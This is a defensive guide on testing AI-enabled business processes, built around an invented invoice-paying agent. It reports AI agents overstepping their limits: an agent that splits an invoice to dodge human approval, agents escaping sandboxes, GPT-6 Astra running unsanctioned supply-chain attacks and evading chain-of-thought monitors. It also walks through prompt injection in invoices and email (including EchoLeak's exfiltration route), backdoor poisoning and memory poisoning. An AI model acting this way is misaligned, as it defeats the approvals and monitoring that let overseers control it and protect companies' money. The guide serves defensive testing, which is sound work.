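# Testing AI-enabled business processes against attack, manipulation and disrupted automated decisions

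## What does an AI compromise exercise test that an outage test does not?

An AI-enabled business process is a sequence of work, such as paying invoices or deciding loans, in which an AI system makes or shapes some of the decisions. Organisations have long run outage tests, in which a data centre loses power or a network link drops and engineers time how long the service takes to come back. In an AI compromise exercise, every server is running and the AI system responds promptly, but some of its decisions are wrong because somebody has manipulated it or because it has gone beyond what its owners meant it to do. The exercise tests whether the organisation notices, stops the damage and gets back to decisions it can trust.

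A compromise exercise tests the integrity of decisions, whereas an outage test mostly tests availability, which means that a service is there when people need it. Integrity means that the service's data and results are correct and that nobody has tampered with them. A company can lose integrity for weeks while its service runs without interruption.

### One process, broken in two ways

The example from here on is an invented company that pays its suppliers through an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools such as email, databases or payment systems. The agent reads 4,000 supplier invoices a day, matches each one to a purchase order and a supplier record, and releases the payment to the account on the record. A person must approve payments of £10,000 or more, but the agent releases smaller ones without anyone checking them first.

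Suppose the company works an eight-hour day, so the agent handles about 500 invoices an hour. In the outage, the agent is down for four hours. In the compromise, payments for 20 invoices a day, averaging £6,000 each, go to accounts a criminal controls.

| | Outage | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The cloud region that hosts the agent fails at 9 a.m. | Somebody has changed the bank details on several supplier records |
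| Invoices handled on the first day | 2,000, with 2,000 waiting | 4,000, as usual |
| First sign of trouble | An automatic alarm, within minutes | A supplier's phone call about an unpaid bill, after ten working days |
| Human approval | Works as normal once the agent is back | Never comes into play, because every diverted payment is under £10,000 |
| Harm | 2,000 payments up to a day late | 200 payments, £1.2 million in all, sent to the wrong accounts |
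| Effect of switching to a second region | Payments resume | Wrong payments continue |
| Way out | Restart the agent and clear the queue | Stop the agent, correct the records, find 200 bad payments among 40,000 and try to recover the money |

The second-to-last row matters most for testing. A spare region protects the company when one part fails on its own, but two copies of the same agent reading the same altered record make the same mistake. Likewise, if the criminal changed the record three weeks ago, last night's backup contains the change.

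A compromise exercise also makes staff practise a decision that an outage exercise does not. Someone has to switch off a service that looks healthy, based on one phone call, while it is still making 3,980 correct payments a day. During an outage, everybody wants the service back and the only disagreement is over how to restore it.

### How the older tests can all pass

The *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the conventional approach to recovery testing. It defines a test as a tool that uses measurable criteria to confirm that a system is operable in the environment an IT plan describes. Its examples include cutting the power to a component and checking that staff can complete a chain of emergency phone calls within a time limit. Such tests often concentrate on recovery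 and backup. The invoice agent passes if it restarts on time with its data identical to the stored copy, even if that copy is wrong.

Fault injection is a more aggressive method in which testers deliberately introduce an error into a system to see how the rest of it responds. Its best-known form, applied to computing infrastructure, is called chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers at Netflix practised it. One program, Chaos Monkey, shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers were on hand to respond. Once a month, Netflix also simulated the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region.

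Each experiment begins with a measure of the system's normal health, which the engineers call the steady state. Netflix mainly used the number of customers starting a video each second. The engineers split a small share of users into two groups, make one service fail for the first group only, and compare the two groups' video starts. If the figures stay roughly equal, the system has coped with the failure.

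Basiri and colleagues focused most on availability. For an online shop, they suggested completed purchases per second as the equivalent measure. The natural counterpart for the invoice process would be payments released per hour, which stays at the expected 500 throughout the compromise.

More recent work uses similar measures. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of the academic and practitioner literature, gives the sample hypothesis that traffic will move from a failed service to a working one within 200 milliseconds without affecting users. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) presents ChaosEater, a system in which language models design and run the experiments. The paper's examples of a steady state are the number of active resources, error rates and response time, all of which can stay normal while an AI system pays a criminal.

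An engineer could use a better measure of the steady state, such as the share of payments that reach the right account, and the rest of the Netflix procedure would still work. But that share is harder to measure than video starts, which a computer can count as they happen. To know whether a payment was right, someone has to check the invoice, the order and the supplier's account independently of the agent, and the company gave the agent that work to save money.

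Penetration testing at least involves an attacker, but it may not cover an agent that pays the wrong account. NIST's glossary entry on *penetration testing* collects several definitions, most of them about evaluators who try to get around a system's security features, often by combining weaknesses to gain more access than any single one would give. If a tester spends two weeks trying to break into the company's payment server and fails, the company can reasonably take some comfort. But when the agent pays the wrong account, it uses its own login and permissions, so it does not get around any security features. The tester might have found the route by which the criminal reached the supplier records, if that route was technical. One broader definition in the glossary covers any test of how well a system resists active attempts to compromise its security, which could include hostile invoices.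 Whether a particular penetration test includes them depends on the scope that client and tester agree, so a company should read the scope before relying on the result.

The same distinction applies to monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), separates "operational" monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, from "functionality" monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, the report concludes that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use are still at an early stage. This conclusion summarises accounts from practitioners and researchers and does not measure how often monitoring fails. The invoice company probably has excellent operational monitoring but may have very little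 functionality monitoring.

### How much disruption is too much

To judge any of these tests, a company needs an impact tolerance, which is the greatest disruption to a service that it has decided it can accept. The term comes from financial regulation. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, requires firms to set an impact tolerance for each important business service. Each tolerance must include a length of time and may include other measures, such as the number or value of transactions affected.

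Suppose the invoice company sets its tolerance at 24 hours without supplier payments. The four-hour outage is within that limit, and the compromise does not count towards it because payments never stop. Suppose the company also sets a limit of £50,000 paid to wrong accounts in any one incident. At £6,000 a payment, the ninth diverted invoice breaches that limit less than halfway through the first day.

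The regulator's supervisory statement on operational resilience, in force since March 2022, treats a service that keeps running with insufficient integrity as outside its tolerance, and says firms should test recovery plans for this kind of failure as well as for outages. The regulator also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot be sure of its data. Paying one's own suppliers would not normally count as an important business service under these rules, which concern services to outside users, but the same reasoning applies. The rules also tell firms to set the tolerance on the assumption that the disruption has already happened, regardless of its cause or likelihood. Applying this to supplier payments, a company can decide how much misdirected money it could tolerate without first estimating how likely anyone is to fool its agent.

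### Attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, and agents that overstep

People often use "AI attack" to mean two different things, and a company that confuses them may test the wrong one. An attack on AI targets the firm's own AI system. For example, a criminal might slip misleading text into an invoice so that the firm's AI agent misreads it. An attack that uses AI can have any target, including a firm with no AI of its own. A criminal might use a language model to write a flawless email in the finance director's style, asking a clerk to make an urgent transfer.

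Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft of NIST guidance, keep the two apart under the headings "Secure" and "Thwart", with a further heading, "Defend", for firms that use AI in their own cyber defence. (The guidance is not final. NIST has closed the comment period and now calls the project the *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence".)

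The headings call for different tests. The draft stresses the speed and scale of attacks that use AI, which leave defenders less time to respond. A firm would therefore test how well its staff handle convincing fakes and how quickly it closes ordinary security holes. For a firm's own AI, the concern is that faults are harder to predict than in other computer systems, and harder to identify and diagnose once they appear. A phishing drill for the finance team does not test whether the agent will accept a doctored invoice. Both problems can occur in one incident, when a criminal uses one AI system to write the text that misleads another.

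An agent can also avoid an approval without any attacker being involved. Suppose the invoice agent has instructions to clear its queue before the end of the month. It reaches an invoice for £14,000, which would have to wait for a person, and splits it into two payments of £7,000. It has permission to make each payment. It has no authority to avoid the approval, but the payment system doesn't stop it because the company wrote that rule for people and never built it into the system as a control.

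Prastik Gyawali, a software engineer, argued in the Nepali Times in 2026 that a bank's ordinary cloud monitoring can show a healthy service while an agent uses legitimate access to attempt something nobody authorised. His article is an opinion piece with second-hand evidence, but the incidents he cites are relevant. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and reached systems at Hugging Face, a separate company. In October, by his account, India's cybersecurity agency CERT-In disclosed that AI agents under test had entered live systems at Indian organisations and read confidential records without the organisations detecting it. The OpenAI case is a loose parallel for an invoice agent, because OpenAI had set its agents cybersecurity tasks, which nobody gives an invoice agent. The Indian case is more troubling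 for a company planning an exercise, because an organisation that fails to detect an intruding agent has no obvious reason to do better with its own.

### Talking, attacking, and breaking the decision

A company can rehearse a compromise in a tabletop exercise, where staff say what they would do as a fictional incident unfolds, while a facilitator feeds them developments and asks questions. Nobody touches the real systems. The exercise follows a compromise scenario, a written account of how the AI system comes to act wrongly. For the invoice company, it might begin with the supplier's phone call. Staff would soon find out whether anyone in the room has the authority to stop the agent and whether they know how to reach the bank. They could not find out from the exercise whether the agent would pay a doctored invoice.

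That requires a live attack, or adversarial simulation, in which testers act as an attacker with a stated goal against the real system or a copy of it. The people or programs that play the attacker are called the red team. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. They argue that AI developers have since narrowed the practice to finding flaws in individual models, and that red teams should also examine the whole system around the model. This is an argument rather than a survey, but the invoice process shows why it matters. If a red team gets the model to label a fake invoice genuine, it has found a flaw in the model, but the company still does not know whether the payment would have gone out or whether anyone would have noticed.

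In the remaining approach, testers withdraw or corrupt the automated decision without simulating an attacker, and watch how the rest of the business responds. Withdrawing the decision tests the fallback, the manual or simpler automated procedure that takes over when the AI system is out of use. Netflix relied heavily on fallbacks. When the service that remembers a viewer's place in a film fails, the film can start from the beginning, which is only a nuisance. A payment has no such harmless default. The company can hold it, which hurts the supplier, or have somebody check it by hand, which takes time.

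Testers might corrupt the decision by putting wrong account numbers into 20 of a day's 4,000 payments in a copy of the invoice process, then count how many the later checks catch. This is fault injection applied to the decision instead of the server. It works equally well whether the imagined cause is a criminal, a bad record or an agent that has overstepped its authority, so it is the easiest way to rehearse a case with no attacker for a red team to imitate. It doesn't measure how hard it would be for a real attacker to produce those 20 wrong payments.

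## How can an AI-enabled business process be compromised?

In the invoice example, a criminal changed the bank details on several supplier records, and the agent sent payments to the new accounts. The criminal could have achieved the same result by wording an invoice to mislead the agent, tampering with the data the agent learned from, or stealing the agent's login. These methods differ mainly in what the attacker must control beforehand, so a company can start by asking who already has that control.

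*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts attacks partly in this way. NIST published the current edition in March 2025 and plans to update it as attacks develop. The catalogue separates predictive AI, which gives a score or a label, from generative AI, which produces text or other content. For each, it lists the kinds of control an attacker may have. The table applies the main kinds to the invoice company.

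| What the attacker controls | At the invoice company | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the system | A supplier submits invoices and learns which ones the company pays | Finding a weakness by trial and error |
| The input itself | The wording and layout of the supplier's own invoice | An adversarial input, crafted to make the model give a wrong output |
| Other material the model reads as it works | An email, a web page or a shared document | Prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in that material |
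| Training data | Past invoices that the company uses to adjust its model | Data poisoning |
| The model | A model file that the company downloads | A hidden behaviour that the attacker can switch on |
| The source code | A software library inside the agent | Almost anything the agent can do |

Any supplier can send invoices and emails, so an outsider can control what the agent reads with almost no effort. Tampering with the training data, the model or its code usually takes more work or help from an insider, but it can affect every later decision instead of one.

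MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS, which lists attackers' techniques alongside case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports that the September 2025 version contains 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. That version also added a label to each technique to show the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means testers have made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. A company that can run only a few exercises could start with the realized techniques.

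MITRE's ATLAS catalogue changes fast. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of a continuing project with industry. That phase ended with the April 2026 updates, and MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, is also gaining techniques that target or use AI, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record for version 20. A list of test scenarios copied from either catalogue a year ago is probably out of date.

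### Inputs that slip under the threshold

Banks, lenders and email providers use classifiers, models that sort each case into a category such as "fraud" or "genuine". A fraud classifier turns the details of a payment into a score, and the bank blocks any payment that scores above a threshold.

Suppose the score is an accurate probability of fraud, p. Blocking a genuine payment costs the bank £20 in complaints and lost business, and allowing a fraudulent one costs £380. The expected cost of blocking a payment is 20 × (1 − p), and the expected cost of allowing it is 380 × p. Blocking is cheaper when p exceeds 20 ÷ (20 + 380), or 5%, so the bank sets its threshold there.

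The attacker wants a payment that is worth stealing and still scores below 5%. Researchers call this evasion and usually describe it as finding the smallest change to an input that moves it into the category the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues report that two groups independently found an effective method in 2013. It calculates the direction in which a small change to the input shifts the model's output fastest. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice, because the attacker can alter any pixel without affecting the others.

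An attacker has much less room to alter a payment. Suppose a criminal tries to spend £900 on a stolen card, and the payment would get a fraud score of 12%. Cutting it to £300 lowers the score to 6%, and spending it at a shop the cardholder already uses lowers it to 3%. The payment goes through, but the criminal has given up two-thirds of the money and has to resell whatever that shop stocks. Making three such payments in an hour could raise the score again, because many classifiers count recent payments. The criminal also can't change the age of the account or the cardholder's history. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same difficulty in network security, where methods developed for images produce inputs that could not exist as real traffic.

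An attacker who knows nothing about a model's design can still probe it by sending inputs and watching the results. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries, but even that can be impractical against a bank, because each try is a real payment on a card that the bank may cancel after a few refusals. Attackers can avoid this problem by training a substitute model and practising on that. Researchers trained a substitute for the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint, then used what they learned from it to get past the real system.

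An attacker's freedom to change the input varies with the process. A spammer can reword a message for free and test it on their own mailbox. A loan applicant can change the stated income and loan purpose but not a credit bureau's file.

Real attackers often succeed without using any mathematics. One study that Vassilev and colleagues cite examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial inputs among them. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample contained only pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it can't be used to estimate how many got through unnoticed. In a US case from 2022, prosecutors said that a man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Testers who try only sophisticated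 methods could miss the simple ones that criminals prefer.

A successful evasion changes one decision at a time, and the bank records the payment as an ordinary approval. The first sign is usually the cardholder's complaint. For a loan, the first sign may be a default many months later, which looks like any other default. If the bank has kept the scores, an analyst who plots those of approved cases might find an unusual number just below the threshold.

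### Instructions hidden in the paperwork

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, as text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this design and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text for the model to treat as instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker is the person using the model. Indirect injection is more worrying in a business process. The attacker plants the text in an email, document or web page for somebody else's AI system to read.

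Suppose a supplier's invoice contains text, invisible on the printed page, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that its record needs updating before payment. The invoice agent loads this text together with its own instructions and the purchase order. If the model treats the text as an instruction, it uses the tool for editing supplier records to enter the new account number. Every later step works correctly, and the company pays the wrong account until somebody complains.

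The evidence in this case is the invoice file and an edit to the supplier record under the agent's name. But an attacker can split the injection, so that the text in the invoice only sends the agent to a web page containing the rest. If the company keeps the invoice but no copy of what the agent read online, the attacker can delete the page, and investigators will have only the part of the injection that was in the invoice.

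*Towards Securing AI Integrated Business Processes* (Engelberg, Shaked et al., 2026) examines a similar case in recruitment, where a candidate hides instructions in a CV. Its method is to list the activities in a process, note what each one must protect, and check which threats to the AI system could violate it. Selecting the best applications depends on the integrity of the model's answers, so a CV with hidden instructions that raise its author's ranking compromises that activity. Receiving applications depends on confidentiality, which such a CV could violate by extracting the company's private hiring criteria. The paper suggests having a person share the selection work and verify the results. The framework is at an early stage and its automated version has not been built, but a team can do the basic exercise in an afternoon with only a diagram of the process.

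Web pages can mislead an agent that does research. Researchers have made AI systems summarize sources falsely, repeat information the attacker supplied, and hide particular sources from the user. If a purchasing agent compares suppliers online, a similar injection could remove a competitor from the shortlist. The list would still look sensible, so the buyer would find the missing name much harder to spot than a changed bank account.

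The success rate of prompt injection varies with the model and with how hard the attacker tries. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences do not fully protect against every technique, and suggest that designers assume an injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. For instance, designers can give the model that reads outside documents fewer permissions than the model that acts.

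### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats for relevant passages and passing those to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. It became public as CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

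The attacker only needed to get an email into an employee's inbox. The email contained instructions for Copilot, which the researchers worded as if they were meant for the employee. Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions did not block the email.

The employee did not have to click on anything in the email. It sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question about related work. Copilot's search then retrieved the email as relevant and passed it to the model along with internal material. The researchers had written the email to match many different questions, which made it more likely to be retrieved.

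The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information in its input into the address of an image on the attacker's server. A browser automatically requests an image's address to display it, so the request would send the information to that server. Microsoft also had protections against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft services that could be made to fetch an outside address for the browser.

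EchoLeak was demonstrated against a product that companies were using, but Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and Aim Labs knew of no victims. Outsiders cannot fully verify this, because Microsoft holds many of the records that would show an attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

The case fits Majumdar and colleagues' argument that red teams should look beyond the model. A team that tested only the language model might have found that it followed instructions in an email, but would have missed the faulty link filter and the overly broad list of approved sites. Without those two flaws, the information would have stayed inside the company. EchoLeak changed no business decision, because Copilot was answering questions. If an agent could also edit records or release payments, an attacker could use it to do damage without needing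 an image to send data out.

### Poisoned training data, documents and memories

Data poisoning means planting false or hostile material in the data from which a model learns or looks up answers. A criminal who does this doesn't need to fool the model afresh each time. The most troublesome form for testers is the backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger.

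Language models are first trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web. Outsiders can tamper with these collections. Some published datasets, for example, are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its contents. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

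Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on an amount of text suited to it, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

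Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

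The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. An earlier study had assumed that an attacker would need 0.1% of the data, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, when a developer adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of examples. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

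Gibberish is convenient to measure, but getting a model to produce it is far from getting an agent to pay the wrong account. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial models go through afterwards, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. When they continued training some poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened. They leave open whether harder behaviours, such as getting an agent to act maliciously in specific circumstances, would need more poisoned documents. Their largest model was also small compared with leading commercial systems. The study suggests that poisoning is more practical than people thought, but it does not show that the attack would work on the model behind an invoice agent.

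The fine-tuning results are more relevant to a business. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker usually has to plant a trigger in the training data and later show it to the model again. A supplier could do both. If the invoice company fine-tunes its model each quarter on past invoices, the supplier's old invoices become training examples and its new ones can carry the trigger. The backdoor might change the model's decision about whether an invoice matches its purchase order. To trace the attack, the company would need to have kept the training set, because nobody can tell from the finished model what it learned from which supplier. To recover, the company would have to remove the bad examples and train the model again.

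Poisoning a document store is quicker. Many business systems, like Copilot, look up relevant documents before answering, so a false document takes effect as soon as the search finds it. Researchers have shown that one crafted document can be enough to steer the model's answers. The attacker needs permission to edit a shared folder or internal wiki, which nearly everyone has in many companies. A new page stating that a supplier is exempt from purchase-order checks could change every decision about that supplier without containing any instructions to the model. This attack is easier to trace, since most document systems record who changed what, and deleting the page ends the problem.

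Some agents also keep a memory, a set of notes carried from one task to the next. An attacker who gets a false note into it during one task can influence later tasks unrelated to the original email or web page. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unofficial summary of the catalogue, lists memory poisoning as a technique that Microsoft confirmed in real use in February 2026. Microsoft's researchers had found companies placing hidden instructions behind "Summarise with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opened the visitor's own AI assistant with a ready-made request that included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

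These companies wanted recommendations, and their attempts to plant notes don't prove that anyone bought anything as a result. But the attempts targeted assistants in everyday use, and employees who use such an assistant to compare suppliers could carry the bias into a purchasing decision weeks later. The note stays in the assistant's memory, where it can serve as evidence if someone thinks to check.

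### Tampered models, plug-ins and suppliers

Most companies download a language model or rent access to one rather than build their own. They then add plug-ins, which are tools from other suppliers that the agent can call. An attacker who controls any of these parts doesn't have to get past the company's defences, because the company itself installs the part.

A tampered model can contain a backdoor from the start. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived both the buyer's fine-tuning and further safety training, so a company can't rely on either to remove one. Comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with the one the publisher provides shows whether anyone altered the file in transit. This check does not help if the publisher was the attacker or if someone tampered with the model before publication.

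A plug-in can compromise an agent through its description or its results. The agent reads each tool's description to decide when to use it, and a malicious plug-in supplier can put instructions there, which is another form of prompt injection. The plug-in can also return false results. Suppose the invoice company buys a service that checks whether a bank account belongs to the named supplier. If a criminal takes over the service and makes it return "match" for certain accounts, the agent will make wrong payments that appear justified. The company's logs will show that the check was carried out every time, and only a second, independent check would reveal the false results.

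Suppliers also hold data. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber attacks, warns in its list of threats, *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), that a break-in at a model provider could expose stored prompts, training data and document stores. A customer may learn of the break-in only when the provider reports it. Even without an attack, a provider may change its model overnight, and the customer may not know why its usual results have shifted until the provider tells it.

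In a copy of the process, a company can replace the account-checking service with a fake that returns false results and count how many bad payments go through. This lets it test the process without attacking its suppliers' systems, which it has no right to do.

### Misusing the agent's keys

An agent needs credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to use other systems. The invoice agent's credentials allow it to read email, edit supplier records and release payments. An attacker can exploit this access by misleading the agent, as with the injected invoice, or by stealing the credentials and using them directly.

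Misleading an agent and stealing its key leave different traces. When an attacker misleads the agent, the payment matches a task in the agent's own log, with an invoice attached. When a thief uses a stolen key, the payment system records a payment by the agent, but the agent's log does not. A company that regularly compares the two logs can catch the thief, but the comparison won't reveal that an agent was misled. Many companies would first have to start keeping the agent's log.

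Either way, the damage depends on what the login permits. FS-ISAC uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than is safe, which allows it to take unintended actions. If the invoice agent could release payments but not edit bank details, the attack would fail at the last step, even though the model had accepted the injected instructions. Testers can log in to a test copy with the agent's credentials and list everything they can do, which checks the permissions without having to trick the model.

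Misused tools can also spread an attack. Researchers have described an email containing injected instructions for an email assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book. The recipients' assistants will then read those emails. One employee's compromised assistant would therefore spread the attack to suppliers and customers from a genuine company address.

MITRE (2026) examined attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that completes tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped the attacks onto ATLAS techniques to find chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on repeatedly. This approach suits a company that can't test every possible attack. If several routes to a false payment all pass through the tool that edits bank details, that tool deserves more attention than any single route.

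### Agents that overstep without an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that happen without an adversary, and ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do. A company that takes all its compromise scenarios from these lists will therefore miss failures that need no attacker, such as the agent splitting a £14,000 invoice into two payments to avoid waiting for approval.

AISI reported an extreme form of this behaviour in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target depends on. In AISI's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation, and did so more often than previous OpenAI models.

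A simulated cyber attack can't show how often an invoice agent would bypass an approval. The comparison with earlier models is more useful to a business because the newer model overstepped more often. A newer model isn't necessarily a safer replacement for an older one, so changing the model behind an agent is a good reason to repeat the tests.

OpenAI, however, reported in a safety overview of Astra that the model was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The two findings can both be right, since one kind of violation can become more common while violations overall become rarer. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

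The system card also describes outside tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a summary by the security company Socket, reports that Astra created fake identities in simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software. Sometimes it asked for permission, received no human approval and carried on anyway. An agent in a business process could likewise bypass an approval step that exists only in its instructions.

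In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to serious harm, each of which needs safeguards. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine cyber evaluations, which run on controlled, simulated networks.

When an agent oversteps, its chain of thought, the working text that many models produce before they act, may be the best evidence of why. If the invoice agent wrote that two smaller payments would avoid a delay, an investigator could distinguish this case from a prompt injection within minutes. But OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor this text, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. The payment records don't depend on what the agent writes about itself, and in this case they would show two payments of £7,000 to the same supplier on the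 same day for one £14,000 invoice.

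## How is a compromise scenario written and played as a tabletop exercise?

A compromise scenario turns one possible attack into a sequence of events, with times, sums of money and people who phone to complain, so that staff can practise responding to it. Most of the work of a tabletop exercise happens before it starts, because the writer has to decide what happened, who could know about it and when.

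### Choosing a process and mapping it

The company should pick a process whose failure would seriously harm the business. Supplier payments are a better choice than meeting-room bookings, because money sent to a criminal is hard to get back. An exercise on payments can also show whether staff have any means of keeping misdirected payments within the company's £50,000 limit.

The writer then maps the process with the people who run it, because the scenario has to follow what they do in practice. The official procedure may require clerks to phone a supplier before changing its bank details, but they may do so only when they have time.

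| Part of the process | At the invoice company | What the writer needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Invoices, emails, purchase orders, supplier records | Who can change a supplier's bank details, and how |
| Model | A language model rented from a provider | Whether the company would know if the provider changed it |
| Tools | Reading email, editing supplier records, releasing payments | Which log records each use, and how long the company keeps it |
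| Approvals | A person approves payments of £10,000 or more | Whether anybody approves a change of bank details |
| Suppliers | The model provider, the bank, the account-checking service | Who answers the phone at each, including at weekends |

In this example, the scenario is based on the approvals row. The company requires approval for payments of £10,000 or more, but not for a new account number. A criminal who gets an account number changed can therefore collect any number of payments under £10,000.

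### Fixing the attacker's goal and access

The criminal's goal needs to be specific enough to write events from, such as diverting £1 million to accounts the criminal controls, without any payment needing approval, before anybody stops the invoice agent. "Compromise the invoice agent" is too vague. The writer can use arithmetic to check whether the goal is achievable. At £6,000 a payment, the criminal needs 167 payments, which take a little over eight working days at 20 a day. If suppliers usually start chasing an unpaid bill after ten working days, the criminal has time to finish, so the scenario is plausible.

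The writer also decides what the criminal controls at the start. Suppose the criminal has broken into one genuine supplier's mailbox and can send invoices from it, but has no login at the invoice company. One of those invoices contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by entering new account numbers on the records of five suppliers. Those five send a total of 20 invoices a day, and the criminal doesn't need to do anything more.

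Writing down what the criminal can access keeps later events in the story plausible. For example, this criminal can't delete the logs on the second day, even if that would add drama, because it would take an administrator's login the criminal doesn't have.

The scenario's severity needs the same discipline. UK financial firms test against scenarios that are "severe but plausible", and the Investment Association (2024), the trade body for British investment managers, publishes a guide to calibrating them. One aim of the guide is a common understanding of what is unlikely to be severe enough for an effective test. A single diverted payment of £6,000 would not be severe enough, since the company could absorb the loss and carry on. If the criminal diverted all 4,000 payments a day, so many suppliers would call to complain that nobody would have to work out whether anything was wrong. Diverting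 twenty a day would breach the company's limit on the first day and still be few enough to go unnoticed.

### Starting after the attack has worked

An assumed-compromise exercise begins after the attacker has succeeded, and the players have to accept that. Without this rule, an engineer may spend the first hour explaining why the agent would never have followed instructions in an invoice. Even if the engineer is right about that invoice, the finance team would leave without having discussed how to stop the agent, which they would need to know whatever the cause. Impact tolerances likewise assume that a disruption has happened, whatever caused it.

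The drawback is that the exercise does not test prevention. It can also lead the company to prepare for something no attacker could do, which is one reason to decide first what access the criminal has.

An earlier start makes sense when a person could stop the attack. If a clerk had to approve each change of bank details, the exercise could open with the clerk receiving the request. In the invoice company's process, nobody checks the doctored invoice before the supplier record is changed, so the players would have nothing to decide for ten days. The scenario therefore opens on the eleventh working day, when the criminal already has £1.2 million.

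### Six events and the decisions they force

Exercise planners call each new piece of information an inject. A good inject forces someone to choose between two options that both have drawbacks. This sequence would fill a session of about three hours.

| Scenario time | What the players learn | The decision |
|---|---|---|
| Day 11, 9.40 a.m. | A supplier phones about 40 unpaid invoices. The payment system shows all 40 as paid. | Does the clerk treat this as a routine query or report a possible fraud, and to whom? |
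| 10.15 a.m. | The account number on the supplier's record differs from the one on its older invoices. The agent's status page shows no faults. | Should the company stop the agent, or only block payments to this supplier? Who can order it? |
| 11 a.m. | A second supplier phones with the same complaint. | If the agent is still running, does anybody stop it now? If not, which urgent payments should staff make by hand? |
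| 11.45 a.m. | The bank asks which payments to recall, and says the newest are the likeliest to be recoverable. | Does the company send a partial list now or a full list later? |
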